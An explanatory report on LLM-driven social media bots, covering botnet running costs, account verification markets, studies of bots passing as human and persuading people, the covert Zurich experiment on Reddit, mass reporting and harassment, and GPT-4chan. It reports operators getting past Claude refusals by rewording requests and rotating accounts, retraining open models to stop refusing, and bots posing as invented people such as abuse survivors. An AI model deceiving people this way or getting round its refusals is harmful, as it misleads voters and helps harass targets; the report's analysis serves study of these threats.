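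Millions of such tests would also need an enormous audience. Suppose 0.5% of viewers repost one version of the mayor story and 0.6% repost another. By the standard sample-size formula, an operator would have to show each version about 86,000 times to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. That is 172,000 views for one test and 172 billion for a million tests. A thousand accounts with 60 outside followers each could get at most 60,000 views from a single round of posts. Larger differences are easier to detect, and likes or replies may give quicker answers than reposts. But however quickly a swarm can write, it still has to wait for enough people to respond before it can learn what persuades them.

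Menczer wrote in a 2026 article that the threat of swarms is "no longer theoretical" and that the evidence suggests such tactics are already in use. The evidence described in the article, fox8 and the simulation, supports parts of this claim, but neither is a swarm as defined in the *Science* article.

### What the text costs

The case for taking LLM-driven bots seriously doesn't depend on swarms. Even simple ones make conversation extremely cheap. AI companies usually charge by the token, a unit of text that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Suppose a botnet of 1,000 accounts sends 20 replies a day from each account, and for each reply the model reads 1,500 tokens and writes 100:

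1,000 × 20 × 1,500 = 30 million tokens read a day

1,000 × 20 × 100 = 2 million tokens written a day

In September 2026, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download it, run it privately and modify it. DeepSeek also runs it for paying customers, at an off-peak price of 1 yuan per million tokens read and 4 yuan per million written (TechNode, 2026). At that price, the botnet's replies would cost 30 + 8 = 38 yuan a day, or about $5.40 at seven yuan to the dollar. Each reply would cost less than a thirtieth of a cent.

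The same work costs twice as much at peak times. In early September, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed the peak hours as weekdays from 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC. A person in New York would be asleep for much of that time, so a bot posing as one could stay inactive then and avoid some of the higher price.

Other assumptions could raise or lower the daily cost. DeepSeek charges only 0.02 yuan per million tokens for text it has recently processed and stored. If 1,000 of the 1,500 tokens were instructions and persona that qualified for this discount every time, the cost would fall to about 18 yuan. If instead the model wrote 500 tokens of reasoning before each reply and DeepSeek billed them as output, the cost would rise to 78 yuan.

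Letting the model choose actions could cost more than the writing. If each account checked the platform 100 times a day and the model read 30 short posts each time, at 50 tokens a post, it would read another 150 million tokens a day. That reading would add only 150 yuan, or about $21, a day. Without a language model, an operator would need 84 people to write 20,000 replies a day, if each person wrote one every two minutes for eight hours.

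### What the accounts cost

To register an account, a user generally has to enter a code that the platform sends to a phone number. Vendors in a large market get around this by keeping thousands of SIM cards and selling the codes, usually called verifications. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks daily verification prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

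In the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $0.10 for X, $0.08 for Meta, $0.11 for TikTok and $1.02 for WhatsApp, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Prices varied even more by country. The average across platforms was $0.26 for a US number and $4.93 for a Japanese one, partly because SIM cards cost more in Japan and buyers there have to show photo ID.

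When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference came from the type of phone number. Many platforms can now recognise virtual numbers, but a number on a physical SIM card from an ordinary phone company looks like any other customer's.

| Expense for 1,000 accounts | Cost |
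|---|---|
| 20,000 replies a day, off-peak | $5.40 a day |
| The same replies at peak prices | $10.90 a day |
| Model reads the feed to choose actions | $21 a day extra, off-peak |
| X verifications, if all of them work | $100 once |
| X verifications, if 21% work and the vendor charges for failures | $476 once |
| Verifications at the Japanese average price | $4,930 once |

In the cheapest case, verifying the accounts costs about as much as 18 days of replies. The Jerusalem Post notes that the platform may still block an account after a successful verification. If X removed each account after a week on average, the operator would have to replace about 143 a day. That would cost $14 a day, which is more than the text costs. The $14 doesn't include the software, the internet connections that disguise where the accounts come from, or the operator's time.

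In the month before national elections, verification prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram. The researchers suspect influence operations, because those apps can reveal which country a phone number comes from, so an operator has to buy local numbers. They found no link between prices and elections on Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily pose as a resident of another.

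### What money and models don't supply

An account that has just been verified has no history or followers, and the platform has little reason to recommend its posts. Fox8's accounts were mostly old, which would have made them look more trustworthy, but a language model can't give a new account a creation date from seven years ago. Whoever runs the account can only have the model fill it with harmless posts and wait. The operator of a network of about 1,000 fake X accounts aimed at Malaysia included such a warm-up period, but Anthropic still found no evidence that the network's content had spread into genuine communities.

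Followers are for sale too, but a bought follower is usually another fake account. The University of Cambridge cites a 2022 study in which about ten euros bought some 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments on a typical post. Each comment cost about five cents, well over a hundred times what the text of a reply costs now. Most of that price must have been for things other than writing, such as the accounts and the vendor's profit, so cheaper text will lower it only a little.

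A language model can, however, help a bot gain human followers. Suppose one in every 200 replies persuades somebody to follow the account. The botnet in the example would gain 100 followers a day, or nine per account after three months. At one in 20, it would gain 90 per account. Even at the lower rate, the text would cost about five cents per follower, so infiltration is affordable if the accounts last and people find them worth following. But recipients can report uninvited replies, so the accounts that seek followers most actively may be the first to be removed.

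Schroeder and colleagues use Russia's 2016 Twitter operation to illustrate the limits of human operators, who are expensive and slow to revise their messages. Language models remove much of that expense and delay. But the Russian posts mostly reached people who probably agreed with them already, and writing ten times as many for the same followers wouldn't have changed that. A modern botnet would have to find undecided voters and hold their attention. Researchers have directly tested the separate question of whether a bot's conversation would then change their minds.

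### Why open-weight models matter

A company that runs a model on its own computers has two main ways to stop a bot operator. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, and it can watch how customers use the model and ban those who abuse it.

Both methods have some effect. In Anthropic's simulated campaigns, the ordinary version of Mythos Preview refused both tasks from the start and completed almost nothing, while the version without that training met more than half of the criteria on one of them. Refusals also exposed fox8. But many of the requests a botnet needs aren't obviously harmful. A request for a friendly reply about football looks the same whether it comes from a fan or from an operator who wants fans to follow his bot. Anthropic reports that when Claude refused some of the Malaysian operator's requests, he negotiated milder wording and carried on building. The operator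 in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, so banning one would hardly have slowed him down.

With an open-weight model, an operator can avoid dealing with the company that made it. DeepSeek (2026) posted the files for V4.1 Flash online. Its licence lets anyone download, modify and run the model, as The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* explains. DeepSeek can't see the requests sent to a private copy, and it has no account to close. If the model refuses a request, the operator can train it further until it stops refusing. In 2023, Yang and Menczer already expected operators to turn to models without safeguards, and they noted that a user of an open model can also remove any hidden watermark meant to identify its text. If DeepSeek withdrew the files, copies already downloaded would keep working.

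V4.1 Flash is far too large for a home computer, with 552 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model. Most people who want to use it will therefore pay DeepSeek or another company to run it, and that company can still ban them. An operator who insists on privacy must either rent powerful machines, which could cost much more than $5.40 a day for a botnet this small, or use a smaller model. A smaller model may be good enough to write two-sentence replies to strangers.

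Many operators evidently still prefer commercial services. The ones in Anthropic's 2026 report kept using Claude despite refusals and bans, even though they could have downloaded open-weight models. Convenience and quality are probably part of the reason. Because they used Claude, investigators could see their requests and, in some cases, their plans, which social media companies never see. When an operator moves to a private model, the AI company can no longer see this evidence or refuse requests, and investigators have only the accounts' public behaviour and the platform's own records.

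## Can LLM-driven bots pass as people and change their minds?

Passing as human and persuading people are different abilities, and researchers have mostly tested them separately. A bot that chats about football may fool everyone who talks to it without changing anyone's vote, while people may give up a belief after talking to a chatbot that openly identifies itself as one.

### Passing as a person

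For *LLMs Among Us*, Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner (2024) ran an early experiment on a customised version of Mastodon. They wrote ten personas, most modelled on real accounts that had drawn attention in politics, and ran each one on GPT-4, Llama 2 Chat and Claude 2, which made 30 bots. Students discussed world news with the bots in three four-day rounds. The students knew that some accounts were bots, but not how many. Afterwards they ticked the accounts they thought were bots, and they classified only 42% of the accounts correctly.

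This score is lower than a coin toss would give because the survey counted every unticked account as a guess of "human", and most of the accounts were bots. Each round had 30 bots and about 12 people, so a student who ticked nothing would have scored about 29%. A calculation from the published figures suggests that the students ticked about 23% of the bots and 10% of the people, so they missed most of the bots but weren't guessing at random.

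The experiment was also small, with 36 survey forms from 26 people. The students had to play personas too, using the same descriptions as the bots, which probably made it harder to tell students and bots apart. The choice of persona affected how hard a bot was to spot much more than the choice of model did. Two of the hardest bots to spot posed as a freelance journalist who joked about pop culture and a young woman who wrote about politics and the environment.

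In the newest comparable study, *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 786 adults took part in ten-minute text chats in groups of three. The groups ranked survival equipment, debated a dilemma about self-driving cars or invented a film plot. In many groups, one or two members were AI agents with ordinary names such as Kevin. Nobody told the participants this until after the chat, when they had to label each teammate as human, AI or "not sure". They labelled 32% of the AI teammates as AI, but also 28% of the human ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

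Participants often based their suspicions on quick replies or a scripted tone, which were poor clues. Software that analysed the conversations found better clues and identified the AI in 95% of the groups that had exactly one.

People can do better when they are looking for AI. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), participants in group chats knew they would have to identify the humans, and they were right 72% of the time. The AI agents in those chats wrote much longer messages than the people, which may have made them easier to identify.

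But people who are looking for AI don't always spot it. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each participant chat with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then choose which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, participants chose it over the real person 73% of the time. They chose Llama 3.1, given the same instructions, 56% of the time. They chose GPT-4o, the baseline, 21% of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

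Readers can also mistake an entire LLM-generated discussion for a real one. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants failed to pick out the human Reddit conversation in 39% of cases, even though the researchers used only basic prompts to generate the others.

| Setting | Did people know to look for AI? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| News discussions on Mastodon, 2024 | Yes | 42% of accounts classified correctly |
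| Tasks in groups of three, 2026 | Not until after the chat | "AI" label for 32% of AI teammates and 28% of human ones |
| Timed group chats, 2026 | Yes | 72% correct |
| Chat with a person and a model at once, 2025 | Yes | GPT-4.5 with a persona chosen as the human 73% of the time |
| Reading whole Reddit discussions, 2025 | Yes | Human discussion missed in 39% of cases |

In an ordinary feed, nobody asks readers to judge whether an account is human, so most may never consider it. But a suspicious reader can check an account's age, old posts and photographs, which participants in most of these tests could not do. Several tests also used models from 2023 or 2024, and bots running on newer models might pass where those failed.

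Participants in the study by Yan and colleagues also mistook more than a quarter of their human teammates for AI. Schroeder and colleagues warn that people may falsely accuse others of being bots to discredit them.

### Imitating a type of person or a particular one

A bot that poses as a nurse only has to match what strangers expect of a nurse. If it impersonates a particular nurse, it may also have to fool her colleagues.

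The evidence on whether bots can pass as particular types of people, such as journalists, is mostly indirect, because participants in the tests above judged only whether an account was human. But once readers accept that an account is human, they usually have no way to check the rest of its biography.

A crowd of invented people is harder to make convincing than a single one. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) built personas from the ages, genders, personality types and writing habits of real Reddit users and had AI agents continue real discussions. On a measure of how similar the comments were in meaning, human comments scored 0.225, AI comments without personas 0.541, and AI comments with personas 0.458. The personas made the AI comments less alike, but they were still more alike than the human ones, so an operator who creates 50 characters may find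 that they make much the same points.

Imitating a particular person is easier if the audience has never met them. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), judges chose the most plausible replies from a set that included a volunteer's real messages and imitations by language models. Five strangers chose some of the imitations at least as often as the real messages, while seven people who knew the volunteer chose the real messages most often. In *IMPersona* (2025), people chatted for three minutes with an imitation of someone they knew, and the best version passed 44.4% of the time, according to a later summary by Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues.

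In the newest test, *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built an imitation of the lead author from about 434,000 private messages, a personality test and a 2,400-word autobiography. Friends who had known him for between two and 13 years tried to identify him in ten-minute chats, without knowing that AI was involved. Choosing between the imitation and another friend pretending to be him, they picked the imitation in 7 of 10 rounds. Choosing between the imitation and the lead author himself, they picked the lead author in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, either result could be due to chance.

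Six of the 20 friends said afterwards that they had suspected an AI. Some noticed that the imitation used too many emojis. It also ignored an insult that the author would have answered. One friend recognised him because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party.

A private person's friends may therefore catch a bot that imitates that person, even if it draws on ten years of their messages. Voters who know a local councillor only from her posts are like the strangers, and an operator could imitate her using those posts alone. None of these experiments tested that case.

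### The University of Zurich experiment

The best-known test of covert persuasion took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to comments that change their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts there. Reddit later let the forum's moderators release the comments, and *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the archive of 1,532 comments by 33 accounts.

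The accounts posed as many kinds of people, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

The experiment had three conditions. In the generic condition, models wrote counter-arguments without tailoring them to the poster. In the personalised condition, other models first used the poster's history to guess their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, and the reply drew on those guesses. Both conditions used a combination of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. In the "community aligned" condition, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o that they had trained further on past comments that earned deltas.

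For each post, the software generated 16 possible replies. A language model compared them in a tournament, and the winner went online after a random delay. The researchers also reviewed the comments before posting "to ensure no harmful or unethical content was published", according to their statement, which Willison quotes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The experiment therefore tested selected and supervised comments, not bots posting unsupervised.

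Publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 deltas per account. If all 33 accounts were in that range, they earned between 198 and 396 deltas, or one for every four to eight comments. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025) used an older collection of political and social discussions from the same forum, in which fewer than 1% of comments counted as having changed the poster's view. But that collection includes jokes, asides and long exchanges between commenters, while the bots nearly always posted one full argument per discussion. A fair comparison would need people's serious first replies to the same posts.

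A delta is also a weak measure of persuasion. The poster has asked for counter-arguments, may award a delta after conceding only a small point, and may think differently a week later. Some forum members pointed out that the researchers couldn't be sure all the posters were human.

#### Objections and defence

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. On 26 April the moderators told the forum. They called the experiment "psychological manipulation" (Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*) and objected that nobody had consented to it. They weren't against research in general. They had helped more than a dozen teams, and cited OpenAI, which had tested persuasion on an offline archive of the forum (quoted in Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment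 on Reddit users*).

Ho reported that Reddit called the study an "improper and highly unethical experiment". Reddit's chief legal officer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the accounts and issued what it called "formal legal demands" against the researchers. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, written for the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias said there was "no question" that the experiment was unethical.

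The researchers defended their work partly on the grounds that the subject was important. Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), cites warnings that malicious actors could use AI to manipulate public opinion. This defence has some merit, because an offline archive can show which arguments people rate highly, but not whether an argument changes the mind of someone who thinks a person wrote it.

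Their other defence, that people had checked every comment, is weaker. The reviewers evidently approved comments by a fake survivor of sexual assault, so they can't have counted the deception as unethical. Researchers can also study undisclosed AI without experimenting on people who never agreed to take part. Yan and colleagues hid their AI agents too, but their participants had volunteered for a study, and the researchers told them the truth at the end.

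The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). After the outcry, the preprint was no longer publicly available. The results circulated only in the extended abstract, so they have not had the checks of formal publication.

### What the accounts claimed

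Jaidka and Ahmed had a language model label the released comments. In 43% of them, the account claimed an identity of its own, such as a profession, a nationality or an experience like surviving abuse. In 46%, it referred to someone else's identity. In total, 67% of the comments did at least one of these, and many did both.

The second figure doesn't mean that nearly half of the comments used personal information about the poster, since one of the examples merely mentions teenagers and another mentions Abrahamic religions. The archive doesn't show which comments came from the personalised condition, so nobody can use it to check whether those comments relied on identity more.

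The accounts claimed formal qualifications in only 4% of comments. They cited outside sources such as research or laws in 75% and spoke from experience in 65%. Inventing an experience is convenient for a bot because readers can't check whether a stranger once worked in a school, whereas they can look up a law. The 65% may be too high, because one comment labeled as speaking from experience only argues, in the part the paper prints, that schools need detention to keep order.

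Jaidka and Ahmed compare these figures with earlier research on the same forum, in which most counter-arguments by people contained no claim to authority. They conclude that the bots' habits were "calibrated for persuasive efficiency". This goes beyond their evidence, because they didn't test whether comments with invented identities won more deltas. They also took the human figures from earlier studies, and describe comparing bots and people within the same threads as a priority for future work.

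### Persuasion in controlled experiments

Controlled experiments can measure persuasion better because researchers can assign people to conditions at random and ask their opinions before and after. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, describes two large studies, published in *Science* and *Nature* in December 2025, in which chatbots changed people's views of candidates and policies, often by more than television advertisements do. The chatbots persuaded people mainly by supplying large amounts of information, some of it made up, rather than by tailoring arguments to the individual.

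In the *Science* study, the largest, 76,977 participants in three experiments discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models, some of which the researchers had trained to persuade. In the *Nature* study, the researchers told participants that they were talking to an AI. The chatbots therefore changed minds without passing as human, though the results can't show whether a hidden bot would have done better.

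A bot that hides that it is AI might be more persuasive than one that discloses it. Dönmez and Falenska cite a 2023 study by Karinshak and colleagues in which people often found AI-written messages about vaccination more persuasive than human-written ones, except when the messages were labeled as AI.

Earlier research put more emphasis on tailoring messages to individuals. In a trial by Salvi and colleagues, summarised by Jaidka and Ahmed, people changed their views more after debating a personalised model than after debating a person, and the model's advantage shrank without personalisation. The *Science* study doesn't rule out an effect from tailoring, but it suggests that an operator would gain more from a model that produces plausible facts quickly than from personal data on every voter.

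*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested GPT-4 on 1,968 people in two waves. The model could weaken people's political attitudes but couldn't strengthen them. If this is true generally, bots may be better at creating doubt among a candidate's supporters than at making the other side's supporters more committed.

Dönmez and Falenska tried to explain why AI arguments appeal to people. They used the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of communicative action, which holds that people use language to reach a shared understanding as well as to pass on facts. They generated replies to old posts from r/changemyview and used software to look for nine social signals, such as trust, support and knowledge. Nearly all the AI replies expressed trust in the poster, often with the phrase "I understand your perspective".

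They then gave raters 100 pairs of replies, one by GPT-3.5 and one by a person who had earned a delta. Three people rated each pair, and in 83% of cases the majority thought the AI reply was more likely to change the poster's mind. But the raters were guessing what would persuade someone else, and the paper doesn't say whether they knew which reply came from AI. The human replies that had earned deltas were especially likely to convey knowledge and similarity, and the AI replies conveyed less of both. The raters may have favored politeness that wouldn't have changed the poster's mind.

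### From one conversation to many voters

Participants in persuasion experiments have usually agreed to talk for several minutes, but on a social platform the same people may scroll past a bot's reply in a second. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) therefore treat receiving a message and accepting it as separate steps. They used two survey experiments and a simulation to compare what it costs to persuade voters by chatbot and by ordinary campaigning.

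An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on getting people into a conversation. Suppose 5% of the people who have a full conversation with a bot change their minds. The botnet in the earlier cost example sends 20,000 replies a day. If every recipient had a full conversation, 1,000 people a day would change their minds. If only 2% did, there would be 400 conversations and 20 changed minds. If a third of those changes lasted until the election, each day's replies would leave about seven.

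Over 30 days, that comes to about 200 people. They could decide a close council election if they all lived in the right district, but most people who reply to a bot wouldn't. The 20,000 replies cost about $5.40 a day, or less than a dollar for each lasting change, so bots could be good value for an operator even if nearly everyone ignored them.

Experiments that measure opinions right after a conversation may overstate the lasting effect, because people forget arguments and hear new ones. Some effects seem to last. A 2024 study by Costello and colleagues, cited by Dönmez and Falenska, found that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and its title describes the reduction as durable. But those conversations moved people towards the evidence, and a false belief about a mayor may be harder to maintain if the local paper keeps contradicting it.

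Participants in most experiments have only one conversation, so it is also unclear how the effect of 50 would compare. A bot that saves its conversations with someone and writes to her every week might slowly win her trust, or she might get tired of it and block the account. Researchers therefore can't estimate a botnet's effect by multiplying the effect of one conversation by the number of messages the botnet sends.

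Opponents will also respond, and if two campaigns use equally persuasive bots, their effects may partly cancel out. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that the contest would be even, because platforms often reward posts that provoke outrage and fear, and honest campaigners can't use invented people to spread them. But voters also hear from family, colleagues and journalists. In 2016, the average person in the study of Russian trolls had far more posts from national news media in their timeline than from the trolls.

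### Apparent majorities

Bots might also change minds by making an opinion look common, even without good arguments for it. Schroeder and colleagues call this "synthetic consensus". People often judge what is true or acceptable by what others seem to think, which is reasonable when those people formed their views independently.

Suppose a voter has no idea whether the mayor took a bribe, and thinks that any stranger who has an opinion on it is right 60% of the time. If five strangers independently say that he did, her confidence should rise from 50% to 88%:

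0.6⁵ / (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵) = 0.88

But if one operator runs all five accounts, the voter has counted the same source five times. Her reasoning is otherwise sound, but a single opinion would justify at most 60%. If the operator would have accused the mayor whatever the facts, the accounts provide no evidence.

A scripted botnet can inflate like or repost counts. LLM-driven bots can also give each account its own writing style and its own reason for supporting a view, so that the accounts look independent. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that an operator could plant the same view in communities that normally disagree, so that it seems to have support from both left and right. If people then repeated the view, some of its support would be real.

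Schroeder and colleagues present this as something that may happen under certain conditions, not as a measured effect. Parts of it are plausible, since the experiments on passing as human show that people mistake invented discussions for real ones. However, Chakraborty and colleagues found that AI comments resemble each other, which could make an operator's accounts easier to spot. Twenty accounts that all make the same two points may look like a campaign even to a reader who thinks people run them.

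### Simulated networks

Researchers can't ethically release thousands of manipulative bots on a real platform, so some simulate the public with language models. *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan, 2026) gives each simulated user an opinion between −1 and 1, a level of activity and a level of stubbornness. At each step, one user writes a post that reflects its opinion. All its followers receive the post and update their opinions, depending partly on how stubborn they are.

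They measured polarisation as the variance of the opinions:

P = (1/n) × Σᵢ (oᵢ − ō)²

Here n is the number of users, oᵢ is the opinion of user i and ō is the average opinion. P is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if half the users are at each extreme. The researchers then turned some users into manipulators with extreme opinions, who posted more often and were harder to persuade. Even a few of them increased polarisation considerably. Countermeasures, such as assigning other users to argue back or changing who saw which posts, reduced the effect but generally didn't remove it.

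Some of the increase may come from the formula itself. Suppose 50 users have an opinion of −0.5 and 50 have 0.5, which gives a polarisation of 0.25. If three users on each side become manipulators and move to −1 and 1, polarisation rises 18%, to 0.295, before anyone has read a post. To measure persuasion alone, researchers would have to leave the manipulators out of the calculation.

The simulation also gives manipulators advantages that real bots lack. They are existing users who already have followers, while a new bot has to attract followers. Every follower also receives every post and takes it into account. The simulation is still useful for comparing tactics, such as testing whether manipulators do more damage when they have many connections, but not for predicting how many real voters would change their minds.

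Language models may also respond to a manipulator differently from people. Chakraborty and colleagues simulated discussions among AI agents, then ran an experiment in which 221 students held online discussions over four days, some with AI agents and some without. The simulated agents expressed a much narrower range of ideas than people do, but the students expressed a wider range when AI agents were present. The average similarity of the students' comments fell from 0.40 to about 0.30, which a simulation without people could not have shown.

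## How do bots spread hate speech and harassment?

Some operators use bots to hurt or silence people rather than persuade anyone. Hate speech is abusive language that targets a group, such as people of one religion or nationality, while harassment targets a particular person. Bots can contribute to both in four ways, only one of which requires a bot to write something hateful.

Most obviously, a bot can post hateful text itself. It can also amplify people's hateful posts by reposting them. Or it can provoke people into abusing one another, for example by drawing two hostile groups into the same discussion, in which case people write most of the hate. A group of bots can also overwhelm one person with replies, private messages or false reports to the platform.

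### Brigading and mass reporting

Meta defines brigading as coordinated harassment that aims to "intimidate and silence" people, often through repetitive private messages or mass comments on their posts. It defines mass reporting as coordinated abuse of the platform's reporting system to get accounts or posts "incorrectly taken down", usually to silence someone.

Neither definition mentions automation, and the first two networks Meta reported removing under these rules relied heavily on real accounts. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) links one to an anti-vaccination movement in Italy and France. Its members used real, duplicate and fake accounts to post masses of comments aimed at doctors, journalists and elected officials. The other network, in Vietnam, used mainly real and duplicate accounts to file hundreds or even thousands of false complaints against activists and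 other government critics.

Bots could file such complaints too, and volume helps if a platform reviews each one separately. If reviewers wrongly remove a harmless post 0.5% of the time, a single false report will almost certainly fail. But if 500 bots report the same post and 500 reviewers judge it independently, the chance that at least one of them removes it is 92%:

1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ = 0.92

A platform that reviews the post only once, however many reports it receives, keeps the risk at 0.5%.

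### Why mild posts can add up to harassment

If 1,000 bots each sent a journalist two replies a day asking whether she was sure about her latest story, she would need about five and a half hours a day to read them all, at ten seconds each. She would probably miss messages from real readers and sources, and she might believe that 1,000 strangers were angry with her. Yet a moderator who looked at any one reply would see a fair question, and even a perfect hate speech detector would flag none of them.

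The platform can recognise this as harassment only by looking at the replies together. Davis (2021), in *Advancing Our Policies on Online Bullying and Harassment*, announced that Meta would remove coordinated mass harassment of people at heightened risk of offline harm, such as dissidents, even if no single post broke a rule. For everyone else, the new rule covered "objectionable" content in private messages and on personal profiles and posts. Polite replies to the journalist might not count as objectionable, so her protection could depend on whether Meta considered her at risk.

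Meta needed a limit like this because large numbers of critical replies are often legitimate. A politician who votes to close a hospital may hear from 2,000 people who are genuinely angry about it. Slides from an internal policy meeting, Facebook's *Brigading & Mass Harassment* (2021), therefore propose considering who is behind the replies, how far they coordinate, what they post and whom they target. The slides rank attacks on governments and companies as less harmful than attacks on individuals. They also acknowledge that there was no broadly accepted way to detect or measure brigading. Some outside experts the company consulted pointed out that coordinated and spontaneous attacks are hard to tell apart, partly because one attack can include both.

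### What studies of scripted bots found

*Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems* (Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico, 2018) is an influential early study of tweets about the 2017 referendum on Catalan independence. It covered about 3.6 million tweets from 523,000 users over 12 days. A classifier labelled nearly a third of the users as bots, and these accounts produced 23.6% of the posts. About 19% of all interactions went from bots to people. Three quarters of those were retweets, so the bots were mostly amplifying what people had written.

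The researchers then focused on about 12,000 users with stronger ties, where one user had retweeted the other and also replied to or mentioned them. These users split into supporters and opponents of independence. In both groups, the bots mainly targeted people with many connections. Using software that rates text as positive or negative, the researchers found that the bots matched the tone of the people around them, which was negative among supporters of independence and positive among opponents. Some of the hostile hashtag combinations on the independence side appeared only in tweets by bots.

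Stella and colleagues conclude that bots increased people's exposure to inflammatory content and could have worsened the conflict. The increased exposure is plausible, but a negative tweet isn't necessarily hateful. An accurate headline about the police violence against voters on the day of the referendum would count as negative. People who read and classified 2,413 of the tweets found that the bots had mainly promoted news headlines. The results also depend on the bot detector, because if it mislabelled activists as bots, their angry tweets would have been counted as bot tweets.

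In *Bots and online hate during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Uyheng and Carley (2020) measured hate speech more directly. They collected 12 million tweets with a US pandemic hashtag and 15 million with a Philippine one between March and May 2020. BotHunter, the detector that Ng and Carley also used, labelled about 15% of the users in each country as bots. A second classifier scored each tweet for hate based on its wording, including abusive words and terms for groups of people.

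In both the United States and the Philippines, accounts that looked more like bots were no more hateful than others, and the correlation between bot scores and hate scores was close to zero. The most active spreaders of hate in the US data were people. Bots and people mentioned much the same kinds of groups, mainly races and nationalities in the United States and political groups in the Philippines.

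A link appeared only when Uyheng and Carley divided the users into communities. Hate scores were higher where a community had both high bot scores and dense connections among its members, and in the United States isolation from other communities mattered too. They conclude that bots spread hate most effectively in close-knit groups, but their figures suggest a modest effect. In their final US model, the change in a community's average hate score as its average bot score goes from 0 to 1 is:

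−0.103 + 0.065D − 0.074E

D is the density of connections, from 0 to 1. E is −1 if members interact only with one another and 1 if they interact only with outsiders. In a completely isolated community where every member is connected to every other, the result is +0.036, compared with an average hate score of about 0.11 for US users. In an equally isolated community with hardly any connections, it is −0.029, meaning that more bots are associated with slightly less hate. The model also can't show whether bots make communities more hateful, operators choose communities that are already hateful, or BotHunter mistakes the most active members of hateful communities for bots.

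Bots may have played a larger part in abuse of particular politicians. *(Re)shaping online narratives* covers tweets from December 2019, during Donald Trump's first impeachment. Bots sent at least 26% to 28% of the tweets that used derogatory nicknames for three leading Democrats, compared with 16% of those that used them for the Republican Mitch McConnell. Bots sent at least 22% to 24% of all the tweets in the study, so they were only slightly more common among the insults aimed at Democrats. These figures also depend on a bot detector.

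It is harder to show that bots provoke people. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media* cites research in which anger spread from bots to people in US discussions of COVID-19. But posts by bots and people may become angrier at the same time because both are responding to the same news. A convincing test would compare people who had been contacted by bots with similar people who had not.

### What a language model adds

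If scripted bots send the journalist the same sentence 2,000 times, she can hide most of the replies by muting a phrase. An LLM-driven botnet can word every reply differently. It can also mention her articles, her home town or something she wrote years ago, which is likely to frighten her more than a generic insult. If she answers, it can keep arguing in her language. At the DeepSeek prices in the earlier example, 2,000 replies would cost about 54 cents.

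| Method | Scripted bot | LLM-driven bot |
|---|---|---|
| Posting hate | Repeats prepared text or copies people's posts | Writes new text each time, in many languages |
| Amplifying hate | Reposts it | Can add a different comment to each repost |
| Provoking people | Can start an argument but not follow it | Can respond to both sides for hours |
| Overwhelming a target | Sends messages that the target can filter | Varies the messages and tailors them to her life and work |

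An LLM-driven bot may also become abusive even if its operator hasn't asked for abuse. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) compared how models imitated social media users with and without examples of those users' posts. The models generally avoided toxic language without the examples, but produced some when the examples were toxic. A bot that reads a hostile discussion before replying might be affected in the same way.

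### GPT-4chan

In 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher who makes YouTube videos, used a language model to run an early hate-speech botnet. He further trained GPT-J, an open-weight model, on more than three years of posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan notorious for racist and sexist content. He called the result GPT-4chan and let it post on the same board without telling anyone.

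After trying one bot, Kilcher set up nine more, which made 15,000 posts in 24 hours, according to Fortune (2022). The Next Web said this was more than 10% of all posts on the board that day. He then upgraded the bots and ran them for another day, bringing the total to more than 30,000 posts in 7,000 threads.

Many users were confused at first, but the frequency of the posts led them to suspect a bot, The Gradient reported. Each bot posted more than once a minute, around the clock. Kilcher had also made the posts appear to come from the Seychelles, which users found odd. The board is anonymous, so they couldn't check the accounts' histories, and it took them a few days to work out what was happening, according to *Automated Trolling*.

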